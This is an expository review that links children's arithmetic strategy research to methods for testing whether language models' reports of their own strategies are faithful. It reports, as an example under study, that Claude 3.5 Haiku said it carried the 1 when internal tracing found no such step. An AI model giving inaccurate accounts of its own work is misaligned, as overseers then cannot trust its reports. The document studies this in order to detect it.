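The sums 9+1 and 5+5 show why a child would use different strategies on problems with the same answer. Counting from one takes ten counts on both. The min strategy needs fewer, with one count on 9+1 and five on 5+5. But young children find it harder to count up from a number such as 5 than to count from one. If they need 1 second per count from one and 2.5 seconds per count from a larger number, the min strategy takes 2.5 seconds on 9+1 and 12.5 on 5+5, while counting from one takes 10 seconds on either. Kindergarteners and first graders do use the min strategy much more on 9+1, and counting from one more on 5+5. The simulation learns the same preference from its own speed and accuracy.

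It also produces waves. Each time it counts correctly, it strengthens the link between the problem and the right answer, which makes recall more likely to succeed next time. Accurate counting therefore gradually makes counting unnecessary. A multiplication version got eight of its first ten answers to 8×9 wrong, but was right 99% of the time by the end of its training.

A later test supports the model's assumption that the choice of strategy depends on both the problem and the person. Rhodes, Lukowski and colleagues (2018), in *Individual Differences in Addition Strategy Choice*, gave 30 sums to 376 adolescents and estimated both effects together. The adolescents who still relied on counting were also struggling with mathematics more broadly.

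Because of the confidence check, a child may try to recall an answer, not trust it, and then count. If she says "I counted", she correctly reports where her answer came from but leaves out her attempt to recall it.

### The same theory in a neural network

*A Small Math Model* (Rahman and Shrager, 2025) rebuilt the theory as a small neural network with some features of a language model. The network represents each number as a list of adjustable values and learns which parts of a problem to emphasise. It works with the numbers 1 to 5 and has to learn both to count up and to add.

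The network gives a probability to each possible answer, and Rahman and Shrager treat it as confident when one answer gets most of the probability. When it isn't confident about a sum, it falls back on finger-counting, which uses the counting it has learned so far. The result then becomes a training example for recalling that sum.

Finger-counting increased as the network's counting improved, then declined to zero as recall replaced it. When Rahman and Shrager introduced addition too early, the network's poor counting interfered with its addition, but further training soon fixed this. On 3+4, its early answers included 3 and 4, which repeat a number from the problem, and 5, which comes next when counting 3, 4. By the end, it gave almost all the probability to 7.

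The decline of finger-counting is weaker evidence than it looks. Rahman and Shrager programmed the network to count when its confidence in an answer was low, so counting was bound to decline as practice raised that confidence. The result shows that the theory works with the kind of learning that language models use, but not that language models learn arithmetic this way, since nobody programs an ordinary language model to switch to counting when its confidence is low.

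The network can also add in only two ways, by recall or by finger-counting, so it can't show the contrast between 9+1 and 5+5. Rahman and Shrager leave for later work the ability to match strategies to problems and the discovery of new strategies.

### Which multiplication strategy a model prefers

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, looked for strategy preferences in actual language models. They considered three ways to multiply:

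| Strategy | How it works | A problem that favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Columnar | Multiply digit by digit, carrying as needed | 87×96 |
| Decomposition | Split one number: 47×60 = 40×60 + 7×60 | 47×60 |
| Rounding | Use a nearby round number: 49×51 = 50² − 1 | 49×51 |

A set of 1,000 problems was put together using a formula that estimated how much work each strategy would take. A problem was kept only if one strategy clearly took the least work.

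To measure a model's preference, they gave it a problem followed by the opening words of a strategy, such as "Decomposition: split one factor into place-value parts". They then calculated the model's loss on those words, which is low when the model finds them likely. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69, and if it gives each a probability of 0.1, its loss is 2.30. They compared each strategy with a neutral opening that promised only to solve the problem step by step. These are the differences for two Qwen3-VL models, one with 30 billion parameters and one with 235 billion, on 144 problems presented as text:

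| Opening words | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | −0.51 | +1.47 |
| Rounding | −0.44 | +1.88 |
| Columnar | −0.44 | +2.34 |

Decomposition had the lowest loss in both models, and also when the problems were given as images. The margin was slight in the smaller model, and the larger model assigned a higher probability to the neutral opening than to any of the strategies.

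The strategy with the lowest loss was the one the problem was meant to favour only 28.5% to 34.0% of the time, depending on the model and on whether it saw text or an image. The problems came in three roughly equal groups, so a model that always preferred decomposition would score about a third. These results therefore give little sign that the models matched strategies to problems, as children do on 9+1 and 5+5. A separate set of 30 problems with misleading cues gave some sign of it, as the smaller model came to favour rounding overall.

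Balter and colleagues also reworded the openings, and the match rates changed by only a few points. They take this as evidence that the measure doesn't just reflect familiar wording. But the rates started near a third, and they could also have stayed there because the measure never responded to the problems at all.

Another test compared the loss on a correct step with the loss on a plausible wrong one. On text problems, both models always gave the correct step a lower loss, whichever strategy it belonged to. This suggests that the models can follow all three strategies, but it doesn't show which one they use.

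Balter and colleagues acknowledge the most important limit of their method, which is that it measures how compatible a model is with a description of a strategy and does not identify the model's internal algorithm. Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably assign a high probability to a description of carrying after 36+59, since it wrote one, so by this measure it could look like a model that carries.

### Imposing a strategy

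The researchers then tried to make the models use particular strategies. For each strategy, they trained an adapter on about 1,000 worked examples. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. They tested three adapters on 144 problems, which gave 432 comparisons per model. In the smaller model, one answer went from wrong to right and 113 went from right to wrong. In the larger model, 4 went from wrong to right and 117 from right to wrong.

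Balter and colleagues conclude that the original models have an internal "router" whose choices among strategies work better than imposing any single strategy. The experiment resembles the choice/no-choice method. *Strengths and Weaknesses of the Choice/No-Choice Method in Research on Strategy Use* explains that Siegler and Lemaire introduced this method in 1997 to get unbiased estimates of how well people's strategies work. People who can choose may save a strategy for the problems it suits, which makes the strategy look better than it is. Researchers therefore also test people who have to use one strategy on every problem.

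The adapters provide a less clean comparison. Balter and colleagues trained a control adapter on the format of worked examples, without any of the strategies, and it also did far more harm than good. The damage may therefore come from training on artificial text rather than from losing a choice of strategies.

Adapters for different strategies also changed the models' weights in very different directions. On a scale where 1 means changes in the same direction and 0 means unrelated changes, their similarity averaged 0.11 in the smaller model, compared with 0.26 for adapters from repeated training on the same strategy. This shows that learning to write different procedures requires different weight changes, but the original model might still have had no separate version of each procedure to choose from.

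### Difficulty without a strategy

In the same study, Balter and colleagues measure a multiplication problem's difficulty by its arithmetic load, the total number of digits in the two numbers times the number of nonzero digits. For 47×36 the load is 4 × 4 = 16, and for 47×60 it is 4 × 3 = 12. They tested several models on 10,000 problems, presented as text, images and, where possible, audio. In most cases the load explained roughly half or more of the variation in whether a model was right.

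For problems typed in digits, predicted accuracy fell to 50% at a load of about 53 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74 for the larger Qwen model. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100 and began to make them only at around 360, the load of some multiplications of two ten-digit numbers. It also wrote at least ten times as much as the other models.

Arithmetic load is weak evidence of which strategy a model used, because more digits mean more work under almost any procedure. It is more useful for choosing fair comparisons. For example, 47×36 and 49×51 both have a load of 16, but rounding makes the second much easier. If a model did better on many problems like the second than on problems like the first, that would be some evidence that it rounds, provided it hadn't memorised them.

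### Several procedures in one answer

A child who solves one sum by counting and recalls the answer to the next is mixing strategies across trials, so the question "Which strategy did you use?" has one right answer for each sum. Claude 3.5 Haiku mixed procedures within one answer when it added 36 and 59, estimating the rough size of the sum and looking up its last digit at the same time. Naming only one of these procedures would be an incomplete description of how it reached the answer.

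People can also mix strategies within one answer, though usually one after another. Ardiale and Lemaire (2013), in *Within-item strategy switching in arithmetic*, asked children to estimate sums such as 32+54, starting with either 30+50 or 40+60. After one second the children could switch to the other strategy, and they switched more often when they had started with the poorer one. A child who switches could report both strategies in order, which a model could not do for pathways that run in parallel.

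Parallel procedures seem to be common in models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that, in a range of models, separate groups of neurons produce the different digits of an answer in parallel and independently. Such a model would be largely right if it described working on the hundreds, tens and ones separately, but wrong about the order if it described starting with the ones and moving left.

A report that names one strategy can therefore be incomplete rather than false, if the steps it names contributed to the answer but other steps did too. It is false if it names a step that did not take place. If Haiku had said that it estimated the total, its report would have been incomplete. Haiku instead said that it carried the 1, and the tracing found no such step, so the parallel pathways do not make that claim merely incomplete.

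This distinction could make it too easy to excuse a report. A model might name a pathway that made almost no difference and leave out the one that decided the answer. Researchers need to know how much each pathway contributed, and they can investigate this by disrupting one at a time. If the answer changes, the disrupted pathway probably mattered. If it doesn't, another pathway may have compensated, so a report that named the disrupted one could still be correct.

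Finding an intermediate result inside a model is also not enough to show that its strategy uses that result. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) examined Ouro, a model that runs its layers in repeated loops, on problems such as a+b−c. Partway through, researchers could read both a+b, which is a useful step, and a+c, which is not needed for the answer. On their measure of readability, a+c peaked at 0.46 after the second loop and fell to 0.09 by the fourth, while a+b peaked at 0.45 after the third and fell to 0.22 by the fourth. Someone who looked only after the second loop might have concluded that the model was using a+c to reach the answer.

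A model's behaviour can fit one procedure while another runs alongside it. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) compares simple rules that might explain how models judge which of two quantities is larger. Even where these rules predict a model's choices, the study does not rule out exact calculation, and it notes that both may coexist in the same model.

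### Detecting a mixture across trials

Sorting trials by reported strategy can reveal a mixture, but only if the reports carry some information. Van Maanen, de Jong and van Rijn (2014), in *How to Assess the Existence of Competing Strategies in Cognitive Tasks*, describe a test that needs no reports. Suppose that people use the first of two strategies on a share *p* of trials and the second on the rest. The distribution of their solution times is then

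g(t) = p · f₁(t) + (1 − p) · f₂(t)

where f₁ and f₂ are the distributions for the two strategies. At some time t₀, the two curves cross, so f₁(t₀) = f₂(t₀). Putting this into the formula gives g(t₀) = f₁(t₀), whatever the value of *p*. If an experiment changes only how often people use each strategy, every curve it produces should pass through the same point, known as the fixed point.

Suppose two strategies produce measurements that average 1 and 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and people use the second on 10%, 30% and 90% of trials in three conditions. The averages are then 1.2, 1.6 and 2.8. A single strategy that simply becomes slower could have exactly the same averages, but its curves would cross in different places:

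| Conditions compared | Crossing point with two strategies | Crossing point with one slowing strategy |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| First and third | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Second and third | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The test needs at least three conditions because two different curves always cross somewhere. It also works only when there are two strategies, whereas the children in Siegler's 1987 study reported five.

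Van Maanen and colleagues applied the test to 20 people who switched between tasks. According to one theory, these people sometimes failed to prepare for the switch. The results were 3.4 times more likely if the crossing points were the same than if they differed, which modestly supports a mixture.

The test is less reliable on real data than in theory. Couto, Lebreton and van Maanen (2023), in *Specificity and sensitivity of the fixed-point test for binary mixture distributions*, took solution times from 44 people who had followed two different instructions and mixed them in known proportions. The test's best average score for telling changing mixtures from unchanging ones was 64%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. It did no better than guessing when the proportions changed during the experiment, because people were also speeding up.

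That last problem wouldn't arise with a language model, since its weights don't change from one test problem to the next. A language model also has no solution time, but *Three Boundary Conditions for Computing the Fixed-Point Property in Binary Mixture Data* points out that the measurement can be of any behaviour, so a researcher could use the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

A child may solve 3+4 by counting up today and recall the answer tomorrow, but a model that answers directly does essentially the same computation each time it sees the same prompt. Repeating a sum therefore gives no new information about the model's mixture of strategies. The variation has to come from different sums or different wording, which might change how well each strategy works as well as how often the model uses it. In that case, the fixed point would disappear even if the model did switch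 between two strategies.

The test can't detect mixing within a single answer either. If two pathways contribute to every answer, a change in their relative influence might shift all the measurements a little, much as they would shift if the model used a single strategy that slowed down. So failing to find a fixed point would not show that the model had only one procedure.

### Looking for waves during training

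A trained model may no longer change, but it changed a great deal during training. Developers can save copies along the way, called checkpoints, and researchers can give each one the same sums. This is the closest equivalent to recording a child's strategies week after week.

The clearest example of a wave in models comes from outside arithmetic. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a strategy that uses examples in the prompt. It appeared during training and later gave way to one that relied more on what the model had stored in its weights. The two strategies competed, but they also helped each other develop, which is partly why the first appeared. Similarly, counting in Siegler's simulation helps build the recall that replaces it.

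So far, checkpoints show less sign of one method of arithmetic replacing another. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues tracked the heuristics that they believe produce arithmetic answers in Pythia-6.9B. The model developed its final set of heuristics gradually during training. Disabling the neurons involved greatly reduced accuracy at every checkpoint, including early ones, so there was no sign that the model had first relied on a different method. Some heuristics disappeared during training, but they were less important.

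New abilities can also add to old ones without replacing them. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) describes models that learned quite suddenly to copy facts from the prompt, first exactly and then with the two terms swapped. Later abilities, such as ruling out impossible answers, appeared gradually and together, and seemed to build on copying. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, formed new strategies from simpler steps they had already learned, rather than only using an existing strategy more often.

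The order in which strategies seem to appear can depend on how researchers measure them. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* also followed 18 small models as they learned to solve a+b−c and a−b−c. With a fixed threshold of 0.05, the intermediate result seemed to appear later than the answer. The signal for the answer peaked near 0.97 and the signal for the intermediate result at only 0.06 to 0.26, so the intermediate result's signal had to reach a much larger fraction of its peak to pass the threshold. When the researchers measured each signal against its own peak, the two rose at nearly the same time in one of the two kinds of arithmetic they tested.

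Averages across problems could mislead here, as they did with children's solution times. Suppose a model switched abruptly from one method to another on each sum, but at a different point in training for each. The average over all the sums would show one method gradually replacing the other, even though the model used only one method on each sum at any given point in training. To distinguish this from a gradual change on every sum, researchers would need to track each sum separately across checkpoints.

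## How to test a model's strategy report

To test a strategy report, researchers first have to find out which strategy the model used, without relying on the report. They then have to ask whether the report would have changed if the model had used a different strategy. Psychologists developed most of the tools for the first task, and researchers who examine models' internals developed most of the tools for the second.

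*What Would Falsify It?* is probably the closest existing study to a test that combines reports, behaviour and internal evidence. It measures the effect of an expert's hint on 2,116 questions, examines the models' explanations and intervenes inside the models. But the models' explanations only had to mention a cause, whereas a strategy report such as "I carried the 1" describes a procedure. Researchers have tried parts of a test for procedures separately. The last column of this table lists proposals, not established methods.

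| Step | Already done with models | What a combined test would add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List candidate strategies | Finding several ways that models add | Fixing the list before reading any reports |
| 2. Choose diagnostic problems | Sums that reveal a one-digit lookahead | Matched sums that separate carrying from estimating |
| 3. Collect answers and reports | Answers with and without written reasoning | Silent answers, neutral questions and leading questions |
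| 4. Classify strategies from behaviour | Comparing errors with those a procedure predicts | Odds for each strategy, calculated without seeing the reports |
| 5. Compare with the reports | Comparing stated preferences with actual choices | The same comparison for strategies |
| 6. Confirm the result | Changing internal activity to change an answer | Changing the strategy to see whether the report changes |

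Researchers should make as many decisions as possible in advance. Otherwise they could keep adjusting the list of strategies until one matched the reports. To prevent this, *What Would Falsify It?* divides its questions into three sets. The researchers develop their methods on one set, settle the remaining details on another, and analyse the last set only once. A study of addition could divide its sums in the same way.

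### Choosing strategies and problems

For two-digit sums, the list of candidate strategies should include the carry method, because models report it, the estimate-plus-units method, because researchers have traced it in one model, and recall of the whole sum. Each strategy has to be specific enough to predict which wrong answers will occur and how often. "The model estimates" predicts very little without details, such as that the last digit is always right and the estimates have a standard deviation of 4. With those details, we can calculate what share of answers should be ten too low or ten too high.

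The problems should make these predictions differ but otherwise be as similar as possible, as in matched pairs such as 26+39 and 23+42. Before testing the model, researchers can generate artificial answers from each strategy on the list and check whether their method identifies the strategy that produced them. If the method often attributes answers generated by carrying to estimating, they need more or better problems.

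### Asking in three ways

The model should first give only its answer to each sum, with no mention of strategies. In a second set of conversations, it answers and then gets a neutral question, such as "How did you get that?" In a third set, the question suggests a strategy, with "Did you carry?" in some conversations and "Did you estimate?" in others. Each sum needs a new conversation so that earlier questions can't influence later answers.

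A question that comes after a model's answer can't change how the model reached it, so researchers can vary the question's wording while the computation stays the same. They don't have this control with people. A person who describes a strategy on one problem may approach the next one differently, and Kirk and Ashcraft's leading instructions changed solution times as well as reports. If a model's report describes carrying a digit when the question mentions carrying, and estimating when the question mentions estimating, the wording caused the difference, because the sum, the answer and the computation behind it were the same.

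To measure reactivity, researchers can tell the model before it answers that they will ask for an explanation. If the probabilities it gives to possible answers differ from those it gives without this notice, expecting to explain has affected the computation. Researchers should also turn off any hidden reasoning.

Wrong answers often reveal the most about a model's strategy, but a model that has answered 85 to 36+59 may notice the mistake when asked about it, redo the sum, and describe the new working instead. Researchers therefore also need reports on correct answers to similar sums, and whoever sorts the reports into strategies should not know which strategy the errors suggest.

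### Imposing a strategy

To calculate the odds, researchers need to know how often each strategy leads to each mistake. Psychologists can estimate this with the choice/no-choice method, in which people choose their own strategy for some problems and must use an assigned one for others. *Older and Younger Adults Strategy Choices in Multiplication* (Siegler and Lemaire, 1997) demonstrated the method in three experiments.

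The method depends on people following instructions. An experimenter can hear a child count aloud, but may have to ask an adult whether she counted. In that case, the method relies on the kind of report that researchers want to check.

This problem is worse with a language model. Researchers can prompt the model to carry without writing anything, but it may add exactly as it did before. They can make it write out the carrying and count its mistakes, but a model that carries in writing may make different mistakes from one that carries within a forward pass. Training on worked examples, as Balter and colleagues did, has the same weakness, because it teaches the model to write out a strategy. Imposing a strategy can therefore give only a rough idea of the error rates to expect in direct answers.

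### Looking for side effects

One strategy might also leave traces that another would not. *Retrieval or nonretrieval strategies in mental arithmetic?* (Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol, 2007) argues that calculating with two numbers weakens a person's memory of them, because attention moves to their parts and to intermediate results. Recalling the answer should weaken that memory much less.

Fifty-seven students took an operand-recognition test, named after the numbers being added, which psychologists call operands. In one trial, a student might see 9, then 4, then 13, and judge whether 13 was the sum of the first two. The student would then see a 5 and say whether it was one of those two numbers. In other trials, the student only judged whether the third number lay between the first two. The table shows how long students took to recognise the operands.

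| Numbers | After adding | After comparing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit each, sum up to 10 | 1,180 ms | 1,127 ms | 53 ms |
| One digit each, sum above 10 | 1,358 ms | 1,157 ms | 201 ms |
| Two digits each | 1,562 ms | 1,185 ms | 377 ms |

The 53-millisecond difference was not statistically reliable. Thevenot and colleagues concluded that adults recall the smallest sums but often calculate the larger one-digit sums. In a second experiment, people who were good at arithmetic seemed to recall the larger sums too. Thevenot later co-wrote the study arguing that adults count very quickly on some of the smallest sums. If that is right, the recognition test can fail to detect quick counting.

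Metcalfe (2010), in *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults*, suggested that people might be slow after a large sum because it is hard to switch from a difficult task to another one. He repeated the experiment with 24 students and added trials in which they judged whether a number was odd or even, which doesn't require remembering the sum. After adding two-digit numbers rather than comparing them, students took 390 milliseconds longer to recognise a number and 162 milliseconds longer to judge whether a number was odd or even. The difficulty of switching tasks could therefore account for about 40% of the delay in recognising numbers.

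Metcalfe also compared addition with multiplication. Adults report calculating more often when they add than when they multiply, and brain imaging and studies of people with brain damage support this. But in two experiments he found no difference in how well people recognised the numbers afterwards. He concluded that the recognition test is not a reliable substitute for strategy reports.

Thevenot, Castel and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying strategies in arithmetic with the operand recognition paradigm*, replied with three experiments that put another task between the sum and the recognition question, so that switching tasks would slow people equally after adding and after comparing. People still took longer after adding. This answers the objection about switching well, but the missing difference between addition and multiplication is a separate problem.

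The test is unlikely to work on a language model. The numbers stay in the text after the model adds them, so it can look back at them whichever strategy it used.

### Adding a second task

Dual-task tests rely on interference instead of memory traces. If carrying needs more working memory than estimating, a second task should disrupt carrying more. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) applied this idea to models, but it studied sentence comprehension and used arithmetic only as the second task. Sums were mixed into sentences, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". The model had to solve the sums and then answer a question about the sentence.

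People under cognitive load rely more on plausibility and less on grammar. They may read "The cocktail blended the bartender" as if the bartender had blended the cocktail. Emura and Sugawara tested seven models for the same shift. They gave the models a dual task in which they had to read sentences mixed with sums and solve the sums too. They compared this with ordinary sentences and with a control that used the mixed text but let the models ignore the sums.

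GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini tended to have more trouble with implausible sentences when they also had to solve the sums. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally did about as badly when they could ignore the sums as when they had to solve them, so the mixed-up text probably caused their difficulty. Without the control, the difficulty would have looked like an effect of load.

A second task may not help researchers tell whether a model is carrying or estimating. Every token passes through the same layers, so solving another sum doesn't necessarily leave less capacity for the original one. Researchers would first need evidence that the extra task interferes with one strategy more than the other. The control is easier to borrow. Researchers should compare a prompt meant to burden one strategy with a prompt that looks just as complicated but doesn't burden that strategy.

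### Calculating the odds

Suppose a model says that it carries, and researchers collect eight wrong answers to sums that need a carry. Four are ten too low and four are ten too high. Bayes' rule shows how far these errors should change the odds between estimating (E) and carrying (C):

P(E | errors) / P(C | errors) = [P(E) / P(C)] × [P(errors | E) / P(errors | C)]

The left side is the posterior odds, which is how much more likely estimating is than carrying once the researchers have seen the errors. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand. The second compares how well the two strategies predict the errors.

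Suppose that when a model that carries makes one of these mistakes, its answer is ten too low 90% of the time, because the model left out the carry, and ten too high 10% of the time. Suppose that for a model that uses the estimate-plus-units method, each happens half the time. Each low answer then favours carrying by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1, and each high answer favours estimating by 0.5/0.1, or 5 to 1. Together, the four low and four high answers favour estimating by 5⁴/1.8⁴, or about 60 to 1. If the two strategies were equally likely beforehand, the probability of estimating is now about 98%.

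This looks like strong evidence against the model's report, but it depends on the assumed rates. The next table uses the same eight errors with different assumptions.

| Low and high errors if carrying | Low and high errors if estimating | Odds from the eight errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 50% and 50% | 60 to 1 for estimating |
| 99% and 1% | 50% and 50% | About 400,000 to 1 for estimating |
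| 70% and 30% | 50% and 50% | 2 to 1 for estimating |
| 90% and 10% | 93% and 7% | 4 to 1 for carrying |

The last row is realistic enough to be worrying. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimate for 36+59 was near 92. If a model's estimates were centred there with a standard deviation of 4, about 93% of its errors on that sum would be ten too low. Errors that seemed to be strong evidence against carrying would then slightly favour it. Researchers should therefore report the odds for a range of plausible rates.

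The result also depends on which strategies researchers consider. Suppose they add a third, in which the model carries but detects the need for a carry unreliably, so that it omits needed carries and adds unneeded ones equally often. If this strategy also predicts that each type of error makes up 50% of the total, it explains the data exactly as well as estimating does. With all three strategies equally likely beforehand, the probability of estimating falls from 98% to just under 50%. More errors of the same kind would not distinguish estimating from unreliable carrying, so researchers would need sums on which the two strategies predict different errors.

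Even very large odds show only that one strategy on the list does better than another, so it helps to check whether the winning strategy also predicts something new. For example, a model that is estimating should make about as many errors on sums without a carry as on similar sums with one. If it didn't, the odds of 60 to 1 would be misleading.

The calculation also treats the eight errors as independent evidence. Asking a model for the same sum eight times reveals a lot about how it handles that sum but much less about how it adds in general.

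### Combining measures and allowing for mixtures

Psychologists who study decisions often use more than one kind of evidence to classify strategies. *Implementation of the Multiple-Measure Maximum Likelihood strategy classification method in R* (Jekel, Nicklisch and Glöckner, 2010) provides a tool that analyses people's choices, decision times and confidence together. For a language model, researchers could add the probabilities it assigns to wrong answers. But they shouldn't count these probabilities and the errors themselves as independent evidence. If the model picks its answers at random according to these probabilities, they already determine how often each error occurs.

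A person or a model may also use more than one strategy. *Strategy Inference and Switch Detection Method Generalizes to Category Learning*, by Hough, Gluck and Lee, uses a Bayesian method that draws on several measures and looks for switches between strategies, rather than assuming that each person keeps to one.

In the arithmetic example, if six of the eight errors were too low and two were too high, the original rates would favour carrying over estimating by only 1.4 to 1. There might be too few errors to decide, or the model might be carrying on some sums and estimating on others. A mixture in which 37.5% of the errors came from estimating would predict exactly six low errors and two high ones, and would fit the data about twice as well as carrying alone. That is weak support for a mixture, because the percentage was chosen to fit the data.

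### Comparing the classification with the report

Once researchers have classified the strategies a model used, they can compare them with its reports. The raw agreement rate can mislead. If a model carries digits in 90% of sums and reports doing so in 90%, its reports will match its strategies 82% of the time even if the two are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A better test is whether the model is more likely to report carrying when it has carried than when it hasn't, on sums of similar difficulty.

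A second model can provide another baseline by guessing, from each sum and the first model's answer, how the first model reached that answer. If these guesses match the first model's behaviour as well as its own reports do, the reports may contain nothing beyond general knowledge of how sums are usually done.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers judge a model's description of itself by how consistently it matches the model's behaviour across many cases, and train models to be more consistent. But they explain that training can create consistency either by changing the description to match the behaviour or by changing the behaviour to match the description. For example, a model that claimed to carry digits when adding could become consistent by learning to carry. Its reports would then be accurate, but that wouldn't show whether they were accurate before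 the training.

### Changing the strategy

Agreement between reports and behaviour doesn't show that one depends on the other. To test that, researchers would have to change how the model adds, without changing its answer, and see whether the report changed too.

Researchers could look for the effect in the written explanation or in the model's next-word probabilities, and the two can give different results. *What Would Falsify It?* points out that an intervention may slightly change a word's probability but leave the explanation identical, because the same word remains the most likely. If the probability of "carried" fell from 0.90 to 0.70, a model that always chose the most likely word would still write "carried". The shift would be evidence of some connection, but a user would see no difference. Strengthening the intervention until the text changed would not solve this, because a strong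 enough disturbance can change almost any text.

Researchers can't yet switch a large model from estimating to carrying, but they could train copies of a model to add by different rules. One copy might learn from sums in which every carry is missing, so that 36+59=85, and another from sums in which every carry is 2 instead of 1, so that 36+59=105. Neither would see a description of its rule. The researchers would know the right description in advance, as in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with preferences. If each copy described its own rule correctly, its reports would reflect what it had learned.

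However, the training would determine the model's answers but not necessarily its procedure. A copy that always omitted the carry could add each column separately, or it could work out the correct sum and subtract ten. A report of the rule would therefore be easier to verify than a report of the steps. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* makes a similar distinction between a model describing its outputs and describing its internal mechanisms.

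Internal measurements could help researchers compare direct answers with written ones. Sun and colleagues trained probes on plain three-digit sums and found that the probes also worked on addition steps in written solutions. The model therefore represents some of the same information in both cases. It might still use different strategies, but researchers could use the same probes on both to look for a difference.

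### Predicting answers to altered questions

Another kind of test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) gave a second model, the simulator, a question along with the first model's reasoning and answer, and had it predict the first model's answer to an altered question. They also tested the simulator without the reasoning. The difference between the two results shows how much the reasoning improved the predictions, or whether it made them worse.

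In some cases, the alteration removed a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". If the model's reasoning mentioned relying on the professor, the simulator could infer that the answer might change. In other cases, another model wrote a related question, such as one asking for the least of something instead of the most. Hase and Potts kept only the related questions on which the simulator and the first model disagreed about the correct answer. This selects diagnostic problems, because a simulator that would have given the same answer anyway doesn't need the explanation.

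Hase and Potts then trained models to write reasoning that made these predictions easier. When the alteration removed a cue, the simulator's score rose by 35 points. To score well, the simulator had to notice when a cue mattered and avoid claiming that it mattered when it didn't. On the related questions, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement also did not carry over to cues that counted against an answer instead of for it. The training made the models much more open about one kind of influence but did little to make their reasoning a better guide to their behaviour in general.

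Ordinary sums would make a poor test of this kind, because a simulator that can add doesn't need the model's explanation to predict a correct answer. "I carried the 1" and "I estimated the total and looked up the last digit" would both lead it to predict the correct answer to every sum. For the explanation to matter, the simulator would have to predict which sums the model gets wrong and what it answers instead. Carrying and estimating should produce different errors, so the test becomes another way of comparing reports with error patterns.

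An explanation can also help predict a model's behavior without describing its procedure. For example, the statement "I often make mistakes when the ones digits add up to more than 9" could predict a model's errors very well, but it doesn't describe how the model computes the sums it gets right.

### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Hase and Potts distinguish three ways researchers test whether written reasoning is faithful. They test whether it affects the answer, whether it helps to predict the model's other answers, and whether it mentions a cue in the prompt. The same text can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a model's internal activity already contains the answer 95 before the model writes out 36+59 with a carry. Changing the written carry might not change the answer, in which case the reasoning would fail the first test. The reasoning would hardly affect predictions of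 the model's other answers, because the person or model making them can add without it. If the prompt contained a cue and the model mentioned it, the reasoning would pass the third test.

Two measures of the same thing can give different results. Young used three methods to judge whether a model had acknowledged a hint, and they gave different acknowledgment rates. *What Would Falsify It?* reports a result that passed one control but failed a stricter one.

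In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) argues that no single measure is enough for every kind of explanation and every use. The thesis includes a framework for testing how reliable measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness are.

These measures are still useful when they disagree, because they test different things. But a single "faithfulness score" can't show whether a strategy report is true. A study of strategy reports should specify which part of the report it tested and give each result separately, because averaging a strong result about the answer with a weak one about the explanation would hide the difference.

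### Results that would count for or against each view

The combined test could help to decide between the four views of strategy reports, because they predict different results:

| View | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports can be trusted when independent evidence backs them | On matched sums, the errors differ between reported strategies as those strategies predict | The errors are the same whichever strategy the model reports |
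| Reports are reconstructed after the fact | Reports follow the wording of the question, or stay the same when the strategy changes | Reports change with the strategy when the sum, answer and question stay the same |
| Written reasoning is part of the computation | Changing a written step changes the answer by the predicted amount, on problems the model can't solve without writing | The answer ignores the changed step, although the model neither corrected the change nor had an old total to copy |
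| Only internal evidence can settle the matter | Interventions repeatedly contradict strategies that behaviour had strongly favoured | Classifications based on behaviour repeatedly predict what the interventions find |

Some results would support more than one view. Suppose a model's reports closely match its errors, but a second model that sees only the sums and answers names the strategy just as well. The reports would be accurate enough to use, as the first view holds. They could also be reconstructions, because an outsider could have produced them from the sums and answers alone. To tell whether the model draws on its own computation, researchers would have to look at sums where its strategy differs from the one an outsider would guess.

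If a model's reports stay the same after an intervention meant to change its strategy, the reports might be unconnected to the strategy, or the intervention might have failed. Researchers should therefore first check that the model's errors have changed in the way expected from the new strategy. Without that check, an unchanged report does not count against the model, since it might still be accurate.
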